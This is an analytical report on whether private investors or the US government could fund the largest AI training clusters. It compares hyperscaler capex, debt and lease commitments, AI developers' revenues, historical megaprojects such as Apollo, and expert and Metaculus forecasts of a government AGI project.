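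Epoch AI notes that all five companies are increasingly profitable. A company can make a profit while its free cash flow is negative because it pays for its chips at once but deducts their cost from its profits over the years it expects to use them. If it expects $100 billion of chips to last five years, its profits fall by only $20 billion a year. The profit figures are therefore reliable only if chips last as long as companies assume, which is now five to six years. The financial data company FactSet (2026) found in July that rents and second-hand prices were holding up even for Nvidia chips launched three to six years earlier. It attributed this partly to the current shortage, so prices could weaken once supply catches up.

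### How much more they can borrow

By Moody's measure, the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026. FactSet found that four of them had debt around or below one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Their net debt (debt minus cash) was well below 1 to 1.5 times those earnings, the range in which a downgrade typically becomes likely. Moody's thinks most of the large companies can borrow more.

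Between August and November, analysts roughly doubled their forecast of the five companies' combined net debt in fiscal 2028, from $141 billion to $285 billion. Even the higher figure is less than six months of the cash flow that Moody's reports.

Oracle is much nearer its limit than the other four. It has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, and in July S&P Global Ratings cut its credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Many pension funds and insurers restrict what they can lend to companies rated below that. But Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders in its fiscal year to May 2027, so even the weakest of the five still had ways to raise money as of the summer.

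The debt figures leave out most of what the five companies have promised to pay. Moody's counts another $2.8 trillion of commitments, such as leases, purchase contracts and guarantees, up from $350 billion in 2023 (All-Weather Media, *Moody's warns of AI credit risks*, 2026). About $1 trillion of this is for data centre leases that haven't started. Moody's put such leases at $662 billion in a report covered by Fortune (2026) in February.

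Only part of the $2.8 trillion resembles debt. A contract to buy chips next year is part of next year's capex, so the capex forecasts presumably include it already. Leases are closer to debt, because the tenant has to pay whether or not it needs the building. If the $1 trillion of leases ran for 15 years, the payments would average about $67 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the companies' present cash flow. The companies could afford that while business is good, but they couldn't cut it quickly in a bad year. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years and add up to almost three times the capex it plans for fiscal 2027.

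The companies may also have other obligations that outsiders can't see. In October, Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings said that hyperscalers had in effect guaranteed the debts of some data centre projects and smaller AI companies, and that some of these guarantees probably don't appear in any accounts. But he saw no reason yet to change the hyperscalers' ratings, according to 财联社's *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026).

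For those ratings, S&P Global Ratings has to assume that the companies know what they are doing when they invest in AI. It sees a lot of confidential information, but it can't check this. *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) quotes the agency's complaint in a September report that "the big six hyperscalers don't quantify their returns on investment on AI". In its models, revenue growth generally speeds up and capex growth slows in 2028. If that doesn't happen, the companies' earnings will be lower than the agency expects, and so will the amount they can safely borrow.

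Lenders were still supplying very large sums in 2026, but a little less eagerly. American hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025, according to S&P figures cited in FI Desk's *Ratings & Analysis*. Investors offered to buy 3.2 times as many bonds as Amazon was selling in March and 2.5 times as many at a later $25 billion sale. In the weeks before Habib spoke, the bonds of CoreWeave and similar companies had been falling in price, which makes new borrowing more expensive for them.

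### Selling shares

Established technology companies rarely needed to sell new shares before 2026, since they had more cash than they could use. In June, Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion, which FactSet calls the largest share deal ever by a listed company. About $45 billion was for general purposes such as capital spending on AI. Most of the rest would cover taxes on employees' shares, which Alphabet would otherwise have paid from its cash.

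On 26 October, Meta announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of shares to pay for AI. About $60 billion would come from a new class of non-voting shares (Hoffman 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). Meta's sale and the general-purpose part of Alphabet's would together raise up to $140 billion, enough to cover the lower estimate of the six companies' shortfall in 2027.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on the same day. Its seven founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters, and a separate trust will appoint a majority of the board, according to *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Meta and Anthropic are trying to raise the money without the loss of control that Bostrom warned about. If investors accept these terms, founders will have one less reason to stop raising money. FactSet expects OpenAI to follow with its own public sale in 2027.

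Sovereign wealth funds also buy shares in AI companies. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led a $30 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in February 2026. An ordinary shareholding like this counts as private capital, even though the money belongs to a state. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had raised money in public markets before the autumn of 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

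The borrowing and the share sales make sense only if people pay for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important test cases because they sell little else.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion in the second (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). Including that, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion. The adjusted loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third because revenue grew faster than the loss.

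OpenAI's annualised revenue then stopped growing. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Two months are too few to establish a trend, but OpenAI's plans leave little room for a shortfall. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company expects to spend about $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 through 2030. OpenAI has never made a profit, and that gap equals roughly three share sales the size of Meta's.

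Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It spent $5 billion on short-term computing, almost nine times the loss. Some of its revenue presumably depended on that computing, but Anthropic can drop short-term contracts sooner than multi-year leases if demand weakens.

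Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation. Its operating loss was $693 million.

The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). In September, media reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. Blake attributes the $20 billion difference from the current figure to a change of method rather than a collapse in sales.

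In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggested that a big technology company would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue around mid-2026. He was extrapolating, naively by his own account, from a trend of revenue doubling every six months. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic came close by then. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion was equivalent to $27 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue for the whole first half was $16.3 billion, so its annual rate in the second quarter could not have exceeded $65 billion. In the third quarter, the two companies' combined revenue was $27 billion, or $108 billion a year. Aschenbrenner was therefore too optimistic about any single developer, but about right on when the leading developers' combined revenue would reach that scale.

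His forecast is harder to test for the companies it was about, such as Google and Microsoft, which also sell AI. Part of what they earn from AI is rent from OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay part of that rent with money from investors rather than from people who use AI.

### Two customers

Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have signed contracts under which customers will pay them $2.5 trillion. The December report from S&P Global Market Intelligence attributes about 40% of this, or $998 billion, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their revenue has recently been running at about $50 billion and $68 billion a year, respectively. At those rates, paying the $998 billion would take all their revenue for more than eight years.

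The cloud companies can point to these contracts when they ask lenders and shareholders to pay for new data centres. If the developers' sales grow fast enough, the developers can pay the cloud companies, which can then pay their lenders and shareholders. Otherwise, the developers need new investors every year, and the cloud companies' revenue depends on whether the developers find them.

The cloud companies are also among those investors. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. As with Nvidia's investments in OpenAI, some of the money they invest comes back to them as revenue. That revenue is a poor guide to whether the final customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the computers.

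The limit of private finance can't be estimated by adding up what each company could raise by itself, because Anthropic's share price, the cloud companies' bonds and the loans on the buildings they lease all depend on the same future sales of AI. If investors lost faith in those sales, all these sources would shrink together. Anthropic alone has committed to $895.4 billion of computing, some of it from suppliers outside the four, such as SpaceX. Spread over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, a third more than its present revenue.

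If OpenAI and Anthropic paid only half of what they have promised, the four cloud companies would lose about $500 billion of future revenue, a fifth of the total, but the damage would be uneven. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have large businesses that would survive this, and could rent at least some of the computers to others. Oracle has more debt and depends more heavily on OpenAI. Moody's expects much of the risk to move to the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centres, so some of the losses would fall on lenders that few people associate with AI.

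### The autumn fall in share prices

Investors became more nervous in the last months of 2026. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, only slightly below its level a month earlier, according to Xinhua.

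Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending, both of which bear directly on the second step. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Public money wouldn't remove that obstacle, because it is political.

A fall of this size makes it more expensive to raise capital, but not impossible. A company whose shares have dropped 12% has to sell about 14% more of them to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders will dislike the extra dilution, but it's a minor loss if they still expect the next cluster to be profitable.

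Forecasts made after the worst day give no sign that the large companies had cut their plans by early December. Analysts had raised their forecast of the five hyperscalers' capital spending over 2026 to 2030 from $5.3 trillion in August to $5.8 trillion. At the end of November, Moody's repeated that it expected faster spending. It thought demand for AI computing would hold up in 2027, and that shortages of chips and power would make construction slower and more expensive. OpenAI was promising to build more data centres despite voters' opposition, according to a headline cited in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). But companies that have signed leases and ordered chips can't easily back out within a month, so the results they publish in early 2027 will be better evidence of whether they have cut their plans.

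### Paying for the largest cluster

Spending more than the year's cash flow is a normal way to pay for something that will earn money later. Railways, power companies and most home buyers do it. It is a sign that private capital is running out only when lenders and shareholders refuse to cover the difference, or demand returns so high that the investment no longer makes sense. The hyperscalers had not reached that point by December 2026, and four of the five were some way from it.

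Whether the five hyperscalers could also pay for the largest cluster of 2030 depends on how fast the cost of the largest cluster grows. At the three growth rates measured from recent construction, it would cost $240 billion, $800 billion or $1.4 trillion at the end of that year. The table compares these figures with the $5.8 trillion of capex that analysts expect from the hyperscalers over 2026 to 2030, an average of $1.16 trillion per company.

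| Cost of the largest cluster | Share of one average hyperscaler's five-year capex | Share of all five companies' capex |
|---|---|---|
| $240 billion | 21% | 4% |
| $800 billion | 69% | 14% |
| $1.4 trillion | 121% | 24% |

One large company could pay for the cheapest of these clusters from money it already expects to spend. The $800 billion cluster would take up most of its budget for five years. Because the company also has to serve its other customers during that time, it would need partners or a lot of extra financing. An average hyperscaler could not afford the most expensive cluster alone, but a group of them could build it with about a quarter of their combined capex. Belfield's guess that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably need a state therefore looks too pessimistic about what companies could do together, though it may be right about what one would do alone.

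These comparisons somewhat overstate what the companies can afford. Companies spend most of the money for a cluster in the last two years before it opens, not evenly over five, and Oracle is much smaller than the average. The $5.8 trillion is also a forecast, and it includes money the companies haven't raised yet.

Private capital could also reach its limit long before a trillion dollars. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in past investment booms, companies kept building for as long as they expected the next project to earn more than its financing cost, even when interest rates rose, and cut back when they no longer expected it to. It identifies the move from cash to debt before the returns are proven as the main risk in the present boom. On this account, private capital has no fixed ceiling. Whether a cluster is affordable depends on whether its owner can rent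 it out at a profit, so a $100 billion cluster can be too expensive and a $1 trillion one affordable. To judge that, investors would need to know how much the last round of clusters earned, which the hyperscalers have not published.

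## Whether the state could pay more than the companies

Even if private investors reached their limit, the cost argument would hold only if a government could outspend them. The usual examples of large government projects, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, both cost far less in their peak years than the big cloud companies now spend, even after adjusting for economic growth.

### What an Apollo-sized programme would buy

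Two writers for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out if it spent on AI as it once spent on those programmes. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. They put the peak for Apollo at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. If the government spent $244 billion a year for three years and then used all the chips for a single 100-day run, the size of the run would be:

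0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. In the first year, a dollar buys chips capable of 22 billion operations a second, and in each later year it buys 30% more. Running the chips at lower numerical precision doubles their speed, they achieve 40% of their peak, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. The run would be about 6,000 times larger than GPT-4's and more than 200 times larger than Grok 4's.

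Using a second method, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales to American companies and assumed that the government gathered most of those chips into one project. By the end of 2027, the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the results of the two methods.

They estimate that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but this is almost certainly too low. They start from a server that needs 1,275 watts per H100 and add 10% for cooling and other overheads, which gives 38 gigawatts. Newer chips are more efficient, and an improvement of 40% a year roughly halves the total. To reach 7.4 gigawatts, they must also assume that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed draws only 40% of its peak power. Chips in a training run draw much more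 than that, even while they wait for data. Without this last reduction, the project would need about 18 gigawatts. At the half a kilowatt per H100-equivalent planned for Fairwater Wisconsin, it would need about 14 gigawatts before cooling.

The correction affects the schedule more than the budget. Berg and Ho thought the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 could power the whole project and would cost about $8 billion. Those plants couldn't supply 18 gigawatts, and the project would probably have to spread the training run over several sites. But at the same price per gigawatt, enough plants to supply it would cost about $20 billion, less than 3% of the $732 billion the programme would spend over three years.

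Berg and Ho assume that the money and political support for a national project are available, and look mainly at physical obstacles. They neither predict nor recommend such a project. They warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips, and that such a large new buyer could push up prices. A jump of this size would also require intermediate experiments, which take time however much money the project has.

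Delay has already weakened the case. They found that a national project could bring training forward by about two years, but the US government had not started one by December 2026. A three-year programme that began in 2027 would finish at the end of 2029. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had considered whether ordinary growth could produce a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by about then anyway.

### Compared with the companies

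The six companies in Moody's forecast will spend about $800 billion on capex in 2026. The table compares this with what the government spends, or would spend if it repeated its most famous projects.

| Yearly government spending | Amount | Company capex as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, today | $122 billion | 6.6 |
| Apollo's peak share of GDP by Berg and Ho's figure, today | $244 billion | 3.3 |
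| All federal research and development, fiscal 2025 | $192 billion | 4.2 |
| Defence, annual appropriations, fiscal 2026 | $885 billion | 0.9 |
| Everything else in annual appropriations, fiscal 2026 | $996 billion | 0.8 |

The figure in the Apollo row is too high. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 comparison by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), puts Apollo's peak at 0.4% of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's. Apollo took $3 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, so Berg and Ho's 0.8% covers all of NASA, and is probably high even for that. CRS also puts Apollo's peak share of federal spending at 2.2%. Lohn and Musser's estimate of 2.2% of GDP probably comes from mistaking that figure for a share of GDP.

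The old projects look even smaller when measured by their inflation-adjusted cost than by their share of GDP, which measures how much effort a country made. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the programme at $309 billion in 2025 dollars, spread over 13 years. The six companies spend that much in less than five months. The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars, which is less than the estimated cost of Colossus 2 even after adjusting for inflation since then.

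Unlike the companies, a government would have no customers to serve and could put all its money into one project. The five hyperscalers' expected capex from 2026 to 2030 averages about $230 billion a year per company, so an Apollo-sized programme would be like adding one more hyperscaler. In a single year it could pay for the cheapest of the three clusters projected for the end of 2030, which would cost $240 billion, but it would need almost six years to pay for the most expensive. It would be a very strong competitor to any one company, but it would add to private spending on AI rather than surpass it. If chip production couldn't keep up, some of the chips it bought would be ones the companies would have bought themselves if it hadn't outbid them.

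Private owners may already have as many chips as Berg and Ho imagined the government gathering. The size of Colossus 2 and its share of the world's AI computing power suggest a world total of roughly 37 million to 50 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. If they have kept that share, they now own between 27 million and 36 million, a year ahead of the hypothetical project.

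### The money in the federal budget

Federal receipts were $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). That is more than eight times the yearly cash the six companies have left after dividends.

But the government had already committed almost all of its income. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projected revenue of $5.60 trillion for the year, with $4.53 trillion going to programmes that run without a yearly vote, such as Social Security and Medicare, and $1.04 trillion to interest. That left about $30 billion, so the government in effect borrows to pay for everything Congress votes on each year, including the armed forces. It has been spending more than it takes in for much longer than the hyperscalers have.

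Federal research budgets are too small to pay for an AGI project. CRS's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts all federal research and development at about $192 billion in fiscal 2025, and the president requested $181 billion for 2026. An Apollo-sized AI programme would more than double the total. The government has set aside far less than that for AI. The president's science adviser said the $5 billion pledged for AI in government-backed research would come from existing agencies' budgets, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). OpenAI spends that much on computing in about five weeks. The president's 2027 request also includes $1.2 billion for supercomputers under a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget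 Request* (2026).

A president can seek an extra Apollo-sized sum every year for a decade, provided the purpose is military. Fortune (2026) reported in April that President Trump had asked Congress to raise the defence budget from about $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. That increase is twice the Apollo-sized sum. CBO (2026) calculated that the president's budget would add $2.4 trillion to defence appropriations over ten years, or about $240 billion a year, and take $2.6 trillion from other programmes. Congress may not agree, because it has its own priorities. For 2026, it gave all five of the main research agencies more than the president had asked for.

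### Borrowing as if for a war

A government that wanted an Apollo-sized programme could borrow the money. Three years of the programme would add $732 billion to the debt, about 2.3% of GDP. At the 4.3% interest that CBO expects on ten-year bonds in 2027, this would add about $31 billion a year, or 3%, to the government's interest payments.

Aschenbrenner writes that the United States borrowed over 20% of GDP during the First World War and 60% during the Second. At 2026 GDP, those shares are about $6.4 trillion and $19 trillion. The smaller sum is slightly more than the five hyperscalers' expected capex for 2026 to 2030, and the larger is more than three times as much. The state could therefore outspend the companies if it funded AGI on the scale of a world war, but not if it funded it on the scale of the Moon landings.

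But the government would start from a worse position than in the past. Debt held by investors and other outside lenders is already about 100% of GDP. On current plans it will reach 120% by 2036, which Axios' *America's capital crunch* (2026) notes would be higher than the record set after the Second World War. Borrowing another 60% of GDP would raise today's debt to about 160%. In August 2026, the Treasury had $9.7 trillion of old debt to refinance within the fiscal year, and long-term interest rates on its bonds were at their highest since 2007. Wartime borrowing would still be possible, but lenders might demand much higher rates unless they too believed there was an emergency.

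The government and the AI companies also borrow from many of the same lenders. Goldman Sachs projects that debt will fund more than a third of the hyperscalers' AI spending by 2027, according to Axios. If the Treasury borrowed heavily to build a cluster, it would push up the companies' interest rates and make some of their clusters unprofitable. Part of the public money would then replace private money instead of adding to it.

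The state's strongest financial advantage is that its cluster wouldn't have to earn revenue. A company would need about $630 billion of revenue a year to support a $1 trillion cluster. The US government could cover its own repayments, about $279 billion a year, by raising federal receipts by 5%, even if the model earned nothing. Voters would notice a tax rise that large, but the United States could afford the cluster if it were willing to impose one.

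### What the state can do without much money

A government can shorten some waits for power and permits. Berg and Ho note that power plants above three gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. They suggest using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, as a similar priority system did for the Manhattan Project. The government used the act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. They also suggest taking electricity from existing plants near a site such as Abilene. They estimate that this would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity, but the share would be nearly a tenth if the project needed 18 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner wants the federal government to open up land and routes for power lines, and to override the rules of local utilities.

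These measures cost little compared with a cluster. But until manufacturers expand, a priority order gets the project its turbines sooner only by making other buyers wait longer. A government can use the same powers to help a private company, so faster construction is no reason for the state to pay for the cluster or run it.

Pooling the chips that companies already own would have a larger effect. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even if the government couldn't speed up the supply of electricity. Leading training runs grow by about the same factor each year.

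More recent ownership figures support this estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. An Epoch AI researcher's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used slightly under half of Google's chips. The five hyperscalers together owned the equivalent of about 14 million H100s. A laboratory the size of DeepMind would therefore have had about six times as much computing power with all of these chips. Leaving some to serve customers would bring the gain close to Berg and Ho's figure.

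A merger of the AI developers wouldn't achieve this by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computers, so they would bring researchers and rental contracts but few chips. The government would have to deal with the chips' owners, above all the five hyperscalers. Their share of the world's AI computing power has risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, so the government would have fewer owners to persuade or compel than before.

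The government could afford to rent the companies' chips. According to Epoch AI, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, and the 71% held by the hyperscalers would need about 21. Amodei puts the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so renting all the hyperscalers' chips for 100 days would cost roughly $60 billion to $90 billion. This is well under half the cost of one year of an Apollo-sized programme, and the government wouldn't have to build anything.

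The owners would probably refuse at that price. They would have to break contracts with their customers, and businesses that depend on AI would lose it for more than three months. Each company would also hand its machines to a project that might make its own models obsolete. The government could offer much more money or order the companies to cooperate. It can require them to fill its orders before those of other customers, but its legal power to compel more than that is uncertain, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Companies could also pool their chips voluntarily, if competition law allowed it, and gain the same year without public money.

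Pooling chips would give a government project only a one-time gain. After a year or so, ordinary growth would let a single company do training runs of the same size. To stay ahead, the project would have to keep taking most of the new chips or start buying more than everyone else.

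## What past projects and forecasters suggest

The US government led 78% of the most expensive American technology projects in a 2025 dataset, but only 23% of past advances in AI. A giant training cluster belongs in both groups, so a forecast based on past projects could be high or low, depending on which group is the better comparison. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compiled the data for a workshop where forecasters and policy experts estimated the likelihood of a government AGI project.

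### The 2025 workshop

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* asked 11 people to imagine that an American developer builds an AI by the end of 2035 that makes AI research ten times faster. This means a research team with the AI would achieve as much in one week as it would in ten weeks with no AI newer than 2022. The speed-up covers work on algorithms and model designs, but not on better chips or the engineering of large training runs. Such an AI is close to what Aschenbrenner means by AGI.

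Participants then estimated the chance that a government project would build the first such AI, meaning that the state would both control the training and acquire the model. The estimate excludes cases in which a company trains the model and the government takes it afterwards, which three participants thought was more likely.

Six of the participants were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy, with experience at organisations such as the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and two large AI companies. The three-hour online workshop used the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants first gave their own probabilities and reasons. They then read each other's answers, which were shown under pseudonyms, looked at the historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave final estimates. They didn't have to agree, and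 the organisers averaged the final estimates.

The average estimate was 34%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. These ranges averaged 11% to 61%, so the participants didn't think 34% was precise. They also divided the 34% among five forms the project could take.

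| Form of government project | Forecast | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government wouldn't have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Contract with one company | 9% | The company would get public money and some legal protection | Congress may be slow to fund it |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Government laboratories are far behind in computing and talent |
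| Nationalisation during the project | 4% | A sudden disaster could require fast action | The public and lobbyists would probably oppose it |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival could pull ahead | Companies are already trying to build it |

If there were a government project, participants thought there was a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it.

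### What participants said about money

Security was the main reason participants gave for expecting a government project. Three thought the government would be more likely to start one if China seemed close to matching or overtaking the United States. But four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought AGI might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project.

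Anderson-Samways and Delaney do not include companies running out of money among their reasons. Participants mostly treated cost as an obstacle for the government. One doubted that it would spend enough to compete with the leading companies. Another thought a consortium was more likely than the alternatives because it might need only coordination, while most other forms would require Congress to approve enormous spending. One suggested that the government might finance a private contractor, but to speed up progress rather than to replace investors who had left.

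Anderson-Samways and Delaney add that a major national security shock could make the government willing to outspend the industry. In that case, the government would be spending because of security concerns rather than the cost of training.

The 34% is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the chance that the cost argument is right than as an estimate of it. Even if cost were a cause of every government project participants had in mind, they would give the argument only about a one in three chance of being right about the first AI of this kind. Their reasons suggest they would give it a much lower chance.

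Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates of the chance of a government project because of the historical data, and three mentioned the megaprojects in particular. But most of the changes were small, and participants' first estimates closely predicted their last ones. The organisers also provided a tool that turned the historical data into a forecast. With all five groups of past innovations weighted equally, it gave a 59% chance of a government project, with a range of 21% to 88%. Participants thought AI was less likely to follow these precedents than the tool implied.

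There is little evidence about how accurate such workshops are over a decade. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found only two studies that tested the older Delphi method, on which IDEA is based, over long periods. The best forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions about the next year, but that may not help much with a question about 2035.

### Other forecasts

Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, have mostly given lower probabilities. When Anderson-Samways and Delaney wrote their report, the site showed a 13% chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI". In a 2024 snapshot of Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), 90 forecasters gave a 10% chance that the group would be part of a government project. In another 2024 snapshot, users gave a 12% chance that it would be part of a nationalised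 organisation. A nationalised AGI developer would presumably be part of a government project, so the probability of a nationalised developer shouldn't be higher than the probability of a government project. Differences of two or three percentage points between these forecasts probably mean very little.

The gap between 10% or 13% and the workshop's 34% is harder to dismiss. The Metaculus questions aren't restricted to the United States or to AI built by 2035, which should, if anything, make a government project more likely. The workshop's forecasters gave 28%, which is closer to Metaculus than the policy experts' estimate. People who have worked in government may understand its powers better, or may overestimate how often it uses them.

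A newer Metaculus question covers any American AI company or project, not only the one that builds AGI first. In June 2025, 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of one before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). This forecast is the closest to Aschenbrenner's prediction of a project by 2027 or 2028, although taking over a small company might count.

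Forecasters can also expect a government project without expecting it to build the first AGI. In 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* was May 2028. Forecasters gave a one in four chance that the project would start by October 2025, which it didn't, and a one in four chance that it would start after 2038 or never. These forecasts are compatible with a 10% chance that a government project builds the first AGI, because the project could start too late or lose to a private company.

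All these forecasts are from 2024 and 2025. Since then, the government has used export controls to force two models off the market, which might raise the estimates. Private investment has also grown faster than most analysts expected, which might lower them.

### Do expensive projects end up in government hands?

The dataset contains 35 American innovations in five groups.

| Group | Share led by the government |
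|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both civilian and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

The simplest cost argument is that the government has more money than any private actor, so one might expect it to lead very expensive projects. Anderson-Samways and Delaney included the megaprojects for this reason. They used a database compiled by Brian Potter, who writes about construction and infrastructure, and kept projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP at the time. Today that share of GDP would be about $32 billion.

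With so few cases, a small change in the selection can change the percentage a lot. The 78% is probably seven projects out of nine. If two of those seven had been private, the figure would have been 56%.

The database these cases come from also favours government projects. It includes military aircraft and space probes, which have few buyers other than governments. Because it lists individual projects, it tends to miss private investment booms, in which dozens of companies each build part of something much larger.

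More importantly, the data doesn't show that high costs caused the government to take charge. Unlike AI companies, the Manhattan Project and Apollo had no paying customers, so private investors would have had little reason to fund a moon landing even at a hundredth of the cost. The megaproject figure would be better evidence for the cost argument if it included projects that could have made money but were too expensive for private investors.

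The other groups have problems too. Anderson-Samways and Delaney counted only innovations developed in the United States, which excluded the steam engine, the railway, electricity and the car from the general-purpose technologies. Private inventors and companies did most of the work on these, so including them would have lowered the 40%. *Will the US government control the first AGI*, a separate study of past innovations, warns that such research is exploratory and can't provide precise probabilities.

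The 23% for AI probably makes private development look more certain than it is. It covers only American models with over 1,000 citations that Epoch AI considers historically significant, so it would miss a secret government model. Most past AI models also cost very little compared with a modern cluster, so private companies' success in developing them doesn't show that companies can afford a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

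AI spending in 2026 is better evidence on that point. Moody's expects $800 billion of capital spending from six companies, which is about 2.5% of US GDP, or 25 times the threshold for a megaproject. But this money pays for hundreds of separate projects, some abroad or unrelated to AI, so it doesn't count as a single private megaproject.

Individual sites are a fairer comparison. Colossus 2 has cost about $47 billion and Amazon's New Carlisle site about $39 billion, so each site's total cost passes the threshold when compared with one year's GDP. But if that cost is spread over about two years of construction, neither site would quite reach the threshold in a single year. Counting both would raise the number of megaprojects from nine to eleven and lower the government's share from 78% to 64%.

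### Railways and telecoms

In "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", Aschenbrenner gives two examples of very large private investment. Between 1841 and 1850, private investment in British railways totaled about 40% of a year's GDP. Between 1996 and 2001, telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars to build internet infrastructure.

For the United States in 2026, 40% of GDP would be about $13 trillion, or $1.3 trillion a year for a decade. Analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend an average of $1.16 trillion a year from 2026 to 2030. Relative to the size of the economy, Britain's private investors therefore spent slightly more each year than the hyperscalers are expected to, and did so for twice as long.

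American figures for single years lead to a similar conclusion. *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, by the investor Tunguz, estimates that railroad spending peaked at 6.0% of GDP in 1870 and telecoms spending at 1.2% in 2000. As a share of GDP, the six companies' capex in 2026 is about twice the telecoms peak and less than half the railroad peak. These percentages are rough. For example, Tunguz's figure for Apollo's peak is nearly twice the Congressional Research Service's.

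The comparison with railways is less reassuring for a single giant cluster. No railway company had to raise 40% of Britain's GDP, and a company could open one line and start selling tickets before it built the next. AI companies can do something similar if they train models across many linked sites, but not if the largest run needs one enormous site. Railways and fibre-optic cables also stay useful for decades, so investors who overestimate demand can wait for it to grow, while AI chips stay useful for perhaps four to six years.

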